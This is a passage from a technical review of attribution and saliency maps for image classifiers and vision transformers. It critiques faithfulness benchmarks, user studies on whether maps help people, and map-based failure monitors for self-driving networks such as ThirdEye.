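If the map is faithful, replacing high-scoring pixels should cause larger falls, so the correlation should be well above zero. The average correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and networks. On ViT-B/16, all four maps in the earlier table were within 0.03 of zero. A statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

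The set-up explains much of this. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and each run replaces less than half a percent of them, scattered over the whole picture, so most networks' outputs will hardly change. A correlation from only 20 runs is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, when the two quantities are unrelated. The benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 across images, which is what we would expect if they were pure chance.

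In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues attribute the result to the networks instead, arguing that modern vision transformers are too robust to missing regions for the score to measure anything. That may contribute, but the August benchmark tested only one pixel count and one run count, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They are a good reason to distrust this score at these settings, but they are not evidence that the maps are equally faithful. Wu and colleagues found clear differences between methods when they replaced a tenth of the image at a time.

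A related score, the faithfulness estimate, replaces pixels in steps of 448. It came closer to separating the methods, but its result was just short of significance after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055). The score also changed sign between networks, with Grad-CAM getting 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT.

### How many images?

The benchmark is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it uses a single random seed. Its sample is also in some doubt. The HiLRP paper contains the same table of Pointing Game scores with a few additions, and 82 of the 90 scores from August are unchanged, but it gives the sample for the full table as 100 images.

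Two patterns in the August figures also suggest a sample smaller than 1,000:

- On PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT, every Pointing Game score is an even number of hundredths, such as 0.88 or 0.92. Samples of 50 images would always produce this. With 1,000 images it would be a remarkable coincidence.
- The averages for faithfulness correlation typically differ from zero by about 0.03. If the score is pure chance, 1,000 images would give about 0.007, and 50 to 60 images would give 0.03.

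The two papers also describe different ways of rescaling the photographs' pixels. The August paper describes the same rescaling for all eight networks. The September paper describes using each network's own and warns that the wrong rescaling can severely reduce accuracy and invalidate the maps. The identical scores are hard to reconcile with both descriptions.

A score of 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.03 with 1,000 images and about 0.09 with 100. SmoothGrad's lead over Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16, 0.85 against 0.64, is large enough to trust at either sample size. With 100 images, however, we can't distinguish Integrated Gradients or rollout from a random pixel. AttnLRP's score on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.83 in August to 0.78 in September, so its near tie with SmoothGrad is approximate at best.

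### HiLRP and the credit that AttnLRP loses

HiLRP passes the class score backward through a transformer, as AttnLRP does, but adds rules for attention in windows, attention on reduced grids and linear attention. All four of its inventors had worked on the August benchmark. In the new paper they compare their own method with others, so the results need the same caution as other inventors' tests of their own methods.

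The researchers treat conservation as the most important criterion. It requires the scores to add up to the class logit at every layer, which resembles completeness but without a baseline. In their test, AttnLRP kept 0.29 of the total, so if the logit for "boat" were 10, its scores would add up to 2.9. The researchers attribute the loss to AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax. HiLRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the credit through the values, and it kept 0.82.

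A map with a low total can still show which patches matter most. If every score shrank to 0.29 of its size, the heat map would look the same after rescaling. On the base-sized vision transformer, AttnLRP located objects better than HiLRP, with a Pointing Game score of 0.78 against 0.70. But AttnLRP's scores cannot be read as shares of the logit, because they do not add up to it. HiLRP's scores are not reliable shares at the pixel level either, since they added up to 0.77 of the logit on Swin-B but only 0.13 on the smaller EfficientViT.

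The researchers also ran AttnLRP on five of the later networks, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. The maps' scores added up to zero on four of the networks and to about three times the logit on Swin-B. Yet these maps scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on the Pointing Game. A map whose scores cancel to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel, so a location score can't show whether the map divides up the output correctly.

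#### Agreement with Shapley values

One small experiment in the HiLRP paper comes closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers divided each image into segments, estimated each segment's Shapley value, and calculated the rank correlation between these values and each map.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
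| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The experiment used 50 images, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06. SmoothGrad scores higher than Integrated Gradients on Swin-T, but the difference on the other two networks is within the margin. SmoothGrad's large advantage in locating the object on PVT-v2, where it scored 0.92 in the Pointing Game against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, did not carry over to this test. Both methods may score low partly because their maps are finely detailed, while the Shapley values describe whole segments. The table does not include rollout or AttnLRP.

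### Medical images

Medical images are a harder test of whether results carry over, because disease is often faint or spread out and has no clear outline. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but not attention maps. It uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images from MedMNIST, a public collection that includes CT slices, retinal photographs and microscope images. The networks are ResNet-50, a base-sized vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

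The researchers ranked 11 methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability, and averaged each method's ranks. Lower is better, and 6 is the middle. In the table below, "medical" is the average over the study's five groups of medical images.

| Network | SmoothGrad: ImageNet, medical | Integrated Gradients: ImageNet, medical | Grad-CAM: ImageNet, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.5, 4.7 | 5.5, 6.0 | 2.7, 5.5 |
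| Vision transformer | 4.5, 7.3 | 6.7, 6.6 | 2.2, 3.9 |
| CLIP | 2.8, 6.4 | 5.7, 5.4 | 6.2, 4.6 |

Across all datasets, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 and close to last on the vision transformer. The researchers suggest that averaging over noise is counterproductive when gradients pass through attention. Their ImageNet results make this doubtful, because SmoothGrad ranked above the middle on both transformers with ordinary photographs. The drop appeared only with medical images, which are often small pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and with networks adapted to those images. Any of these changes could explain the drop.

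#### Opposite results on stability

The most stable gradient method differs between this study and the August benchmark. Both measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, but they use different scales, so only the order within each row is comparable.

| Network and study | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
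| ResNet-50, *A Benchmark Study* | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Base-sized vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues | 0.70 | 1.11 | 2.69 |
| Base-sized vision transformer, *A Benchmark Study* | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

SmoothGrad is the most stable of the three in one study and the least stable in the other. Part of the reason may be its random noise. If SmoothGrad draws new noise for every map, the map changes a little even when the image does not. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also uses noisy copies of the image, only five of them, and it was one of the most stable methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*.

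The August result agrees better with theory, and the other study has some puzzling stability figures. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, occlusion scored exactly zero, which the researchers attribute to its fixed sliding window. But the plain gradient, which also has no randomness, scored 0.48, and occlusion scored 0.90 with a ResNet-50 on one set of CT images.

The average ranks have another weakness. Of the six measures, one tracks the network's confidence and another its accuracy as the researchers restore a blurred image. The two should usually differ, but in the ImageNet results they are identical to three decimal places for every method and network, so the average in effect counts one measure twice. On several medical datasets, both are 0.500 for every method, so they can't distinguish between the methods.

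#### Attention maps of cells and tumours

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared a gradient-weighted version of rollout with Grad-CAM on four transformers, using 520 microscope images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. It scored both methods on deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better.

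| Network | Blood cells, deletion: Grad-CAM, rollout | Blood cells, insertion: Grad-CAM, rollout | Ultrasound, deletion: Grad-CAM, rollout | Ultrasound, insertion: Grad-CAM, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27, 0.36 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.50 |

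Barekatain and Glocker conclude that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but their figures support this only for DeiT and DINO. For the standard vision transformer and Swin, gradient-weighted rollout had the better deletion score on both datasets, and Grad-CAM did not score best on either measure on blood cells. The Swin results need extra care because rollout has no standard form for that network.

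They also call DINO with Grad-CAM the most faithful combination, although DINO was the least accurate of the four networks on blood cells, at 97.0% against 98.7% for the standard vision transformer. The networks differed in size and training, and deletion and insertion areas depend on a network's initial confidence. DINO's better score may therefore be due as much to the network as to its map.

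## Experiments with people who use the maps

Researchers can compute a benchmark score without anyone looking at a map, but to find out whether a map is useful, they have to give it to people with a task, such as predicting what a classifier will do or catching its mistakes. They also need a group that does the same task without the map, because people can often guess a classifier's label from the photograph alone.

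### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied five images with the labels a network had given them, then predicted the network's labels for seven new images. They did this three times, with fresh images each time. One group saw no maps, and another saw a dummy map, which marks whatever stands out in the photograph without using the network. The other six groups each saw maps from one attribution method, and these methods included SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

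Nobody saw a map during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching people a rule that they could apply to new images. There were three tasks, each with about 240 people after exclusions, or 30 per group:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its labels were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.
- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families that people cannot distinguish by leaf shape.
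- **Foxes.** A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were ones it had mislabelled.

The table shows how often people predicted the network's label correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Dummy map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
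| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Gradient times image | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Participants did significantly better with maps from Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map when the images showed huskies and wolves. For images of leaves, they did significantly better with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. None of the methods helped them with images of foxes.

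Colin and colleagues overstate SmoothGrad's lead when they call it the most useful method. It was the only one with a significant benefit on both of the first two tasks, but Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points on huskies and wolves, compared with 12 for SmoothGrad, and the two were only about two points apart on leaves. The claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none is also weakly supported, because the dummy map lowered accuracy by three or four points on two tasks but raised it slightly on the third.

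#### Faithfulness scores and the benefit to people

The same researchers checked whether deletion test scores predicted these results. Across methods and tasks, the scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to how much a method helped people. Some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

This result is stronger evidence against using deletion to choose a map for people than against the importance of faithfulness, because deletion is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The removal experiments showed that a fine-grained map can score well on deletion by damaging every patch of the image, and that filling the removed pixels differently can change the ranking.

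Another explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ears, a participant still does not know whether the network responds to their length, colour or outline. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. The regions highlighted for the two fox classes looked very similar under every method. However, the comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

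### Explaining mistakes

An earlier study, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), also found that maps did not help people understand errors. Shen and Huang told 150 online workers that a network had mislabelled an ImageNet photograph. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the network's wrong label from five options. In one condition, workers also saw five maps, one from SmoothGrad, one from Grad-CAM and three from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for a small region that keeps the class score high.

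The maps lowered workers' accuracy from 81% to 73% in the first experiment. The second experiment used the same 200 images in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each, and accuracy fell from 73% to 63%. In both experiments, the maps significantly lowered accuracy on errors where the wrong class looked like the right one and on errors where the network had probably relied on the background or scene. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% on look-alike errors and from 59% to 41% on background errors.

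The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so choosing the label that best matched the object or its surroundings was a good strategy. The maps may have distracted the workers from this strategy. Because the workers saw all five maps together, the study cannot show whether SmoothGrad alone would have helped or hindered them.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

People who review an automatic system usually have a different task, deciding whether each prediction is correct. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 laypeople. Everyone saw the photograph and a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence. Four of the five groups also saw one aid each: a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a map from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images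 of the predicted class.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map, and the three heat maps did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar images both made people significantly less accurate. The tests were hard because two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

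Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the unaltered images by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. On ImageNet, the network alone reached 81% by accepting labels above a confidence threshold. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 85%, and people with heat maps reached up to 89%. On dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the network alone, while those with similar images did slightly better (83% against 81%). The similar images helped on an ordinary mix of dog photographs but reduced accuracy on a harder mix. They may have encouraged people to agree with the network, which usually helps when most of its labels are right.

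The prominent-object map helped people about as much as Grad-CAM on ordinary ImageNet photographs, although it contained no information about the classifier. Heat maps may therefore help at least partly by directing people's attention to the object, which would not help them find out what the network relied on.

Eleven machine-learning researchers did a smaller version of the task. The six who saw similar images averaged 77%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68%. The groups were too small to establish which explanation helps more, and no group did the task without an explanation.

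Nguyen and colleagues did not include SmoothGrad in their study, and they dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot because its maps seemed too noisy to be useful. Colin and colleagues' results on leaves suggest that these maps can be useful for some tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also report an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

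#### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how readily people believe a prediction that comes with an explanation, in 19 small studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. For bird species, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%.

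In another task, people saw four possible predictions, each with its own map but no class name, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For birds, people chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% when it was wrong. The maps therefore contained usable information, but they gave people little help when the network was wrong, which is when people most needed to disagree with it.

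Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. They cannot establish this from their data, because no group judged the predictions without maps, and such a group might have believed just as many wrong labels. The comparison with chance is reasonable for the task with four maps, since people without maps or class names would have had nothing to choose between.

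### Results across 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared having maps with having none. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

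The type of task mattered more than the attribution method. Maps helped most consistently with finding a bias in a model, as in the husky task. But in the planted-cue experiments described earlier, SmoothGrad did not help people find a cue that nobody had told them about. Maps consistently failed to help people understand why a model confused similar classes. They rarely helped people classify images, even when medical experts worked with images from their own field.

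Müller also found several studies in which maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In one, people with maps agreed more with the model's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones. In another, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in images that showed none.

### Newer studies and transformer maps

No published experiment appears to have compared people who are given a vision transformer's attention maps with people who get no maps, although a small one would be easy to miss. Müller's review names only convolutional architectures, and its literature search ended in February 2024. The benefits found for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM therefore may not apply to attention rollout.

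Several newer studies ask people about maps but measure something else:

- *MorphoSHAP* (2026) has people name an object when they can see only the part of the image that a map selects, then choose the clearest heat map.
- *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asks 200 people which of the objects in a photograph a heat map is about, then has them rate the map.
- *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asks 65 graduate students whether a plain-gradient map gives enough information and makes them trust the classification.

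These questions favour maps that show a recognisable object. For the classifier that recognised boats by the water, a map of the hull would do well on all three, while a faithful map of the water would probably do badly. The question about trust is also flawed because more trust is an improvement only if the classifications are trustworthy.

*VisionLogic* (2025), which explains models through visual concepts, uses a design closer to Colin and colleagues'. Participants study explanations and then predict the model's output from images alone. A control group sees no explanations.

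### Agreement with human gaze

Researchers have also compared transformer maps with records of where people look. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) used eye-tracking data from people identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs. It also used 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, a dataset that records where people point a mouse instead of where they look. The paper's method, RFEM-Class, multiplies attention by the class gradient, combines the layers separately for each head and keeps only unusually high values.

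The table shows two measures of agreement with gaze and two removal scores for the building photographs. The first gaze measure is a map's correlation with the density of people's gaze. The second, AUC, measures how well a map separates the places people looked at from the rest, with 0.5 expected by chance. The first removal score compares removing the most important patches first with removing the least important first. Higher is better in every column.

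| Map | Gaze correlation | Gaze AUC | Removal in both orders | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| RFEM, without the gradient | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| AttnLRP | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

AttnLRP nearly matched the best score for removal in both orders, but its agreement with gaze was the lowest of the three. RFEM without the gradient showed the opposite pattern. AttnLRP also did badly on insertion, so how far agreement with gaze diverges from faithfulness depends on which removal test we trust. The gaze measures can also give conflicting results. On SALICON, AttnLRP had one of the highest correlations, 0.67, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

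Agreement between a map and human gaze measures how plausible the map looks to people. It cannot measure faithfulness, because it compares the map only with human data and doesn't test what affects the network's output. If a network relied on the water to recognize a boat, people would still look at the boat, so a faithful map would score lower for highlighting the water. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias, because we credit a map for highlighting what we would have used ourselves.

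The human data may come from a different task than the model's. *FovEx* (2024) compares maps of ViT-B/16 with the gaze of people who were looking freely at 1,003 images rather than classifying them. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects the attention head that best matches human gaze, which in one model meant choosing among 784. The researchers take care to score the head on different images from those used to choose it, but the model's output need not depend on that head.

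Colin and colleagues tested a dummy map that marked the parts of a photograph that stand out visually. People who studied it predicted the network's output no better than people who saw no map, so looking natural is not enough to make a map useful. Ayyar and colleagues value plausibility because an explanation also has to make sense to its user, which is a fair point. Colin and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful map can be too complex to use.

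### The risk for human oversight

A smooth map centred on the object may therefore reassure a reviewer without helping them find errors. This is an inference from the results on trust and on maps that ignore the classifier, since no experiment above tested smoothness separately. However, Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps tended to be more useful on images of huskies and wolves.

Such a review might provide little protection, judging by the HIVE figures for birds. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who accept 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones would pass about 650 correct predictions and 67 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted predictions would fall only from 10% to about 9%, and the reviewers would reject some 250 correct predictions. Trained reviewers might do better than online participants, but a high acceptance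 rate is not evidence that a map helps people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

People may also accept a less accurate model because it comes with explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 11 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. An organisation that relies on human reviewers could test whether maps make them too trusting by mixing in predictions it knows to be wrong, showing maps to only some reviewers, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

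## Monitors that use attribution maps to detect failures

A reviewer can miss an error even with an attribution map, and nobody can review every image that a high-volume classifier processes. A monitor replaces the reviewer with a program that computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The program might also detect patterns that people miss, as Cardozo and colleagues' trained classifier did with planted cues. But a monitor has to meet requirements that don't apply to a map meant for a person to view.

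### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs a single number for each input, but the attribution map of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 scores. How the monitor combines them determines what it can detect. For example, the average score rises if the whole map gets brighter, but stays the same if the bright area moves from a boat to the water around it.

A monitor that relies on a number computed from an attribution map also needs that number for every input. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that Chefer and colleagues' relevance method returned a blank map for all 100 images. The model's software returned attention weights that it had not used to compute the prediction, so they lacked the gradients that the method needs. A monitor that treated a blank map as a sign of safety would never have raised an alarm. RISE returned a valid map for all 100 images, but only four of the maps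 contained any positive scores.

An operator has to set the threshold before seeing any failures, so they can't look for the value that best separates failures from successes, as a researcher with a finished test can. Operators usually compute scores for normal inputs and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%. That share is the expected false-alarm rate, but only as long as future inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new camera or a new hospital can change the rate.

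The alarm also has to come in time. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 40 metres in three seconds. Within that time, the monitor must compute the map and the score, and the driver or the car must react. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use up part of that time because they need dozens of passes for each map.

A monitor that uses attribution maps has to improve on simpler signals. A classifier's softmax probability requires no extra computation, and errors are more common when it is low. If the map flags only the errors that low confidence already flags, it isn't worth computing. A fair test compares the two at the same false-alarm rate, or combines the map's score with the confidence and measures the improvement over confidence alone.

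### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images the model handles correctly. The table shows the results for a million images.

| How often the model fails | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 images | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 images | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
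| 1 in 10,000 images | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row, staff would have to check about 112 alarms for each real failure. If each check took 30 seconds, they would spend 84 hours finding 90 failures. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal images. Such a low rate is also hard to confirm, because a test on 10,000 normal images would produce only about one false alarm.

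The last column is the monitor's precision, and its recall is the share of failures it catches. Precision depends heavily on how common failures are, and researchers usually include many failures in their tests so that they have enough to study. A monitor with 50% precision in such a test could have a precision of 1% or less in a system that rarely fails.

### Early monitors for driving

Much of the work on map-based monitors concerns networks that steer cars. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, monitored PilotNet, a convolutional network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. They made maps with VisualBackProp, which multiplies the averaged feature maps of successive layers and does not use gradients. They trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map alone. The training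 maps came from a weakly trained version of PilotNet, because a very accurate version makes too few mistakes to learn from.

Mohseni and colleagues counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. For comparison, they trained another monitor on the camera images instead of the maps.

| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught with maps | Unsafe errors caught with camera images |
|---|---|---|
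| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot at small steering angles but not at all in the sharpest turns. Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell from the table which monitor is better, because a monitor that sounded an alarm at every frame would catch 100% of the errors. Their approach also requires examples of errors for training, but many of the failures that worry operators are ones they have never seen.

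In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on VisualBackProp maps of familiar roads. Because the autoencoder has learned only these maps, it should reconstruct maps of unfamiliar scenes badly, so a bad reconstruction serves as a warning that the scene is unfamiliar.

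The familiar images came from real drives in Mountain View, California, and the unfamiliar ones from a model car on an indoor track. The average similarity (SSIM) between a map and its reconstruction was about 0.7 for the roads and close to 0 for the track. The monitor classified all 500 track images in the test as novel. With the same similarity measure, maps also separated the two groups better than camera images did, so the maps themselves contributed to the result.

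This was an easy test, because an indoor track looks very different from a public road. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the road images instead, the scores of normal and altered images were closer together. They also state that they do not try to determine whether the steering is correct. The monitor would raise a false alarm if the network steered well on a new road, and would miss the failure if it steered badly on a familiar one.

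### ThirdEye

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tried to predict the failures of DAVE-2, a network that outputs a steering angle. The paper's "attention maps" come from SmoothGrad, with 20% noise and 20 copies of each image, and show which pixels affect that angle. DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and no attention layers, so ThirdEye provides evidence about SmoothGrad, not about the attention of a vision transformer.

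ThirdEye works like this:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for every camera frame.
2. Reduce the map to one score. The three options are the average of the map's values, the average change since the previous map, and the error of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving.
3. Group the scores into windows of about one second, and keep either the highest or the average score in each window.
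4. Fit a smooth curve, a Gamma distribution, to the window scores from normal driving. Set the threshold at the value that 5% of normal windows should exceed.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a window exceeds the threshold.

The first two options measure something different from what the researchers intended. The researchers expected the average to fall before a failure, because the highlighting would become weaker and more scattered. But the monitor raises an alarm when the score is too high, and it still caught 89% of the failures when it used the average and took the highest score in each window. So the maps were probably brighter before a failure.

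The second option is meant to detect highlighting that shifts from frame to frame. But the formula averages signed differences, so increases and decreases cancel, and only the change in the map's average remains. If the highlighting moved from the lane markings to the trees without changing the map's average, the score would be zero. Taking the absolute difference at each pixel before averaging would detect this movement.

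#### The 98% figure

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator, where a network trained in sunny weather drove a car at 30 miles per hour. They recorded 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and 20 sunny laps with faulty versions of the network, which a program had created by introducing typical mistakes into the training data or settings. They counted a failure each time the car left the track, which happened 349 times in total.

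ThirdEye's headline result is that it predicted 98% of misbehaviours three seconds ahead, using the second option and the highest score in each window. Its precision was 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. SelfOracle, an autoencoder that reconstructs the camera images instead of the maps, predicted 75% of misbehaviours three seconds ahead, with a precision of 27%.

The researchers set ThirdEye's alarm threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they report precision, not the measured false-alarm rate. Even if ThirdEye met the target exactly, one normal window in 20 would set off an alarm, which for one-second windows means 180 false alarms per hour of safe driving. No driver would tolerate taking over that often, but a car could respond to an alarm with something milder, such as slowing down.

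ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle may also be smaller than it appears. Stocco and colleagues combine precision and recall into a score called F3, which gives recall much more weight. For the most extreme weather, they report an F3 of 80 for ThirdEye and 33 for SelfOracle, an improvement of 142%. But SelfOracle's average precision of 23% and average recall of 87% in that weather correspond to an F3 of about 68. The difference could be due to very uneven results across laps or a mistake in the table.

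#### Does the alarm predict when the car will fail?

A more serious problem is that, according to their description, the researchers counted false alarms only on sunny laps with the sound network. An alarm while the car drives safely through snow therefore does not count against the monitor.

A monitor that could only recognise snow, and sounded an alarm throughout a snowy lap, would be credited with predicting every failure on that lap one, two and three seconds ahead, without any loss of precision. A monitor that recognised a faulty network would do equally well on the other laps. ThirdEye's recall was 100%, 99% and 98% at one, two and three seconds, as we would expect from an alarm that sounds almost continuously.

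A monitor that gave early warning of failures could produce the same figures. Stocco and colleagues show one failure in which the score rises a few seconds beforehand, but one example is not enough to establish how often this happens. A warning that the weather is unfamiliar is also useful, but a simpler device could provide it. To test for early warning, researchers would also have to count the alarms raised while the car drives safely in snow and while it drives safely with a faulty network.

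### ThirdEye against ensembles

Two of ThirdEye's inventors later compared it with other monitors in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The study used the same simulator and recordings, but adjusted the windows to each recording's actual frame rate because the earlier 15-frame windows did not all cover the same amount of time. After this change, there were 265 failures to predict.

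The new monitors measure the network's uncertainty directly. A deep ensemble consists of several steering networks trained from different random starting weights, and its alarm score is how much their steering angles differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with random units switched off each time, and measures how much the angle varies. The table gives averages over all conditions and over one, two and three seconds before the failure.

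| Monitor | 2022 study: precision, recall | 2024 study: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (SmoothGrad maps) | 44%, 99% | 24%, 88% |
| SelfOracle (camera images) | 31%, 86% | 60%, 79% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | not tested | 37%, 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | not tested | 78%, 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | not tested | 96%, 94% |

ThirdEye's recall at three seconds fell from 98% to 82%, and three quarters of its alarms were false. An ensemble of five networks had higher recall and more than three times the precision.

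ThirdEye still did much better than SelfOracle with faulty networks, with 95% recall against 57%. This makes sense, because on a sunny road the camera images look normal even if the network is faulty. The maps therefore do contain information about the network that the images lack. But the ensembles also did well on these laps, so the information is available without maps.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. For each monitor, Grewal and colleagues report the threshold that performed best on the test failures, which an operator would not know in advance. ThirdEye's threshold allowed 5% false alarms in normal driving and the five-network ensemble's allowed 0.1%, which helps to explain the gap in precision. But the ensemble kept its high recall at the stricter threshold, which is a real advantage. The ensembles also used newly trained steering networks, while ThirdEye monitored the older ones.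 There is less reason than usual to suspect that the researchers handicapped a rival's method, because two of the three had helped to create ThirdEye.

The stricter thresholds also depend on the fitted curve. In the 2024 study, two laps of normal driving produced 11,031 images, or about 12 minutes at 15 frames per second. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false alarm in those roughly 735 one-second windows, so a few laps can't confirm the rate. If the curve is right, the ensemble would raise about four false alarms an hour, compared with ThirdEye's 180.

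ThirdEye was also slow. Grewal and colleagues report that it was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. If they mean the five-network ensemble, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye needed about 260 milliseconds, while a camera with 15 frames per second leaves only 67. The measurements used an ordinary processor, and a graphics processor would narrow the gap. Stocco and colleagues had expected uncertainty methods to be slower than ThirdEye. ThirdEye has the advantage of working with an existing network, whereas an ensemble requires training several.

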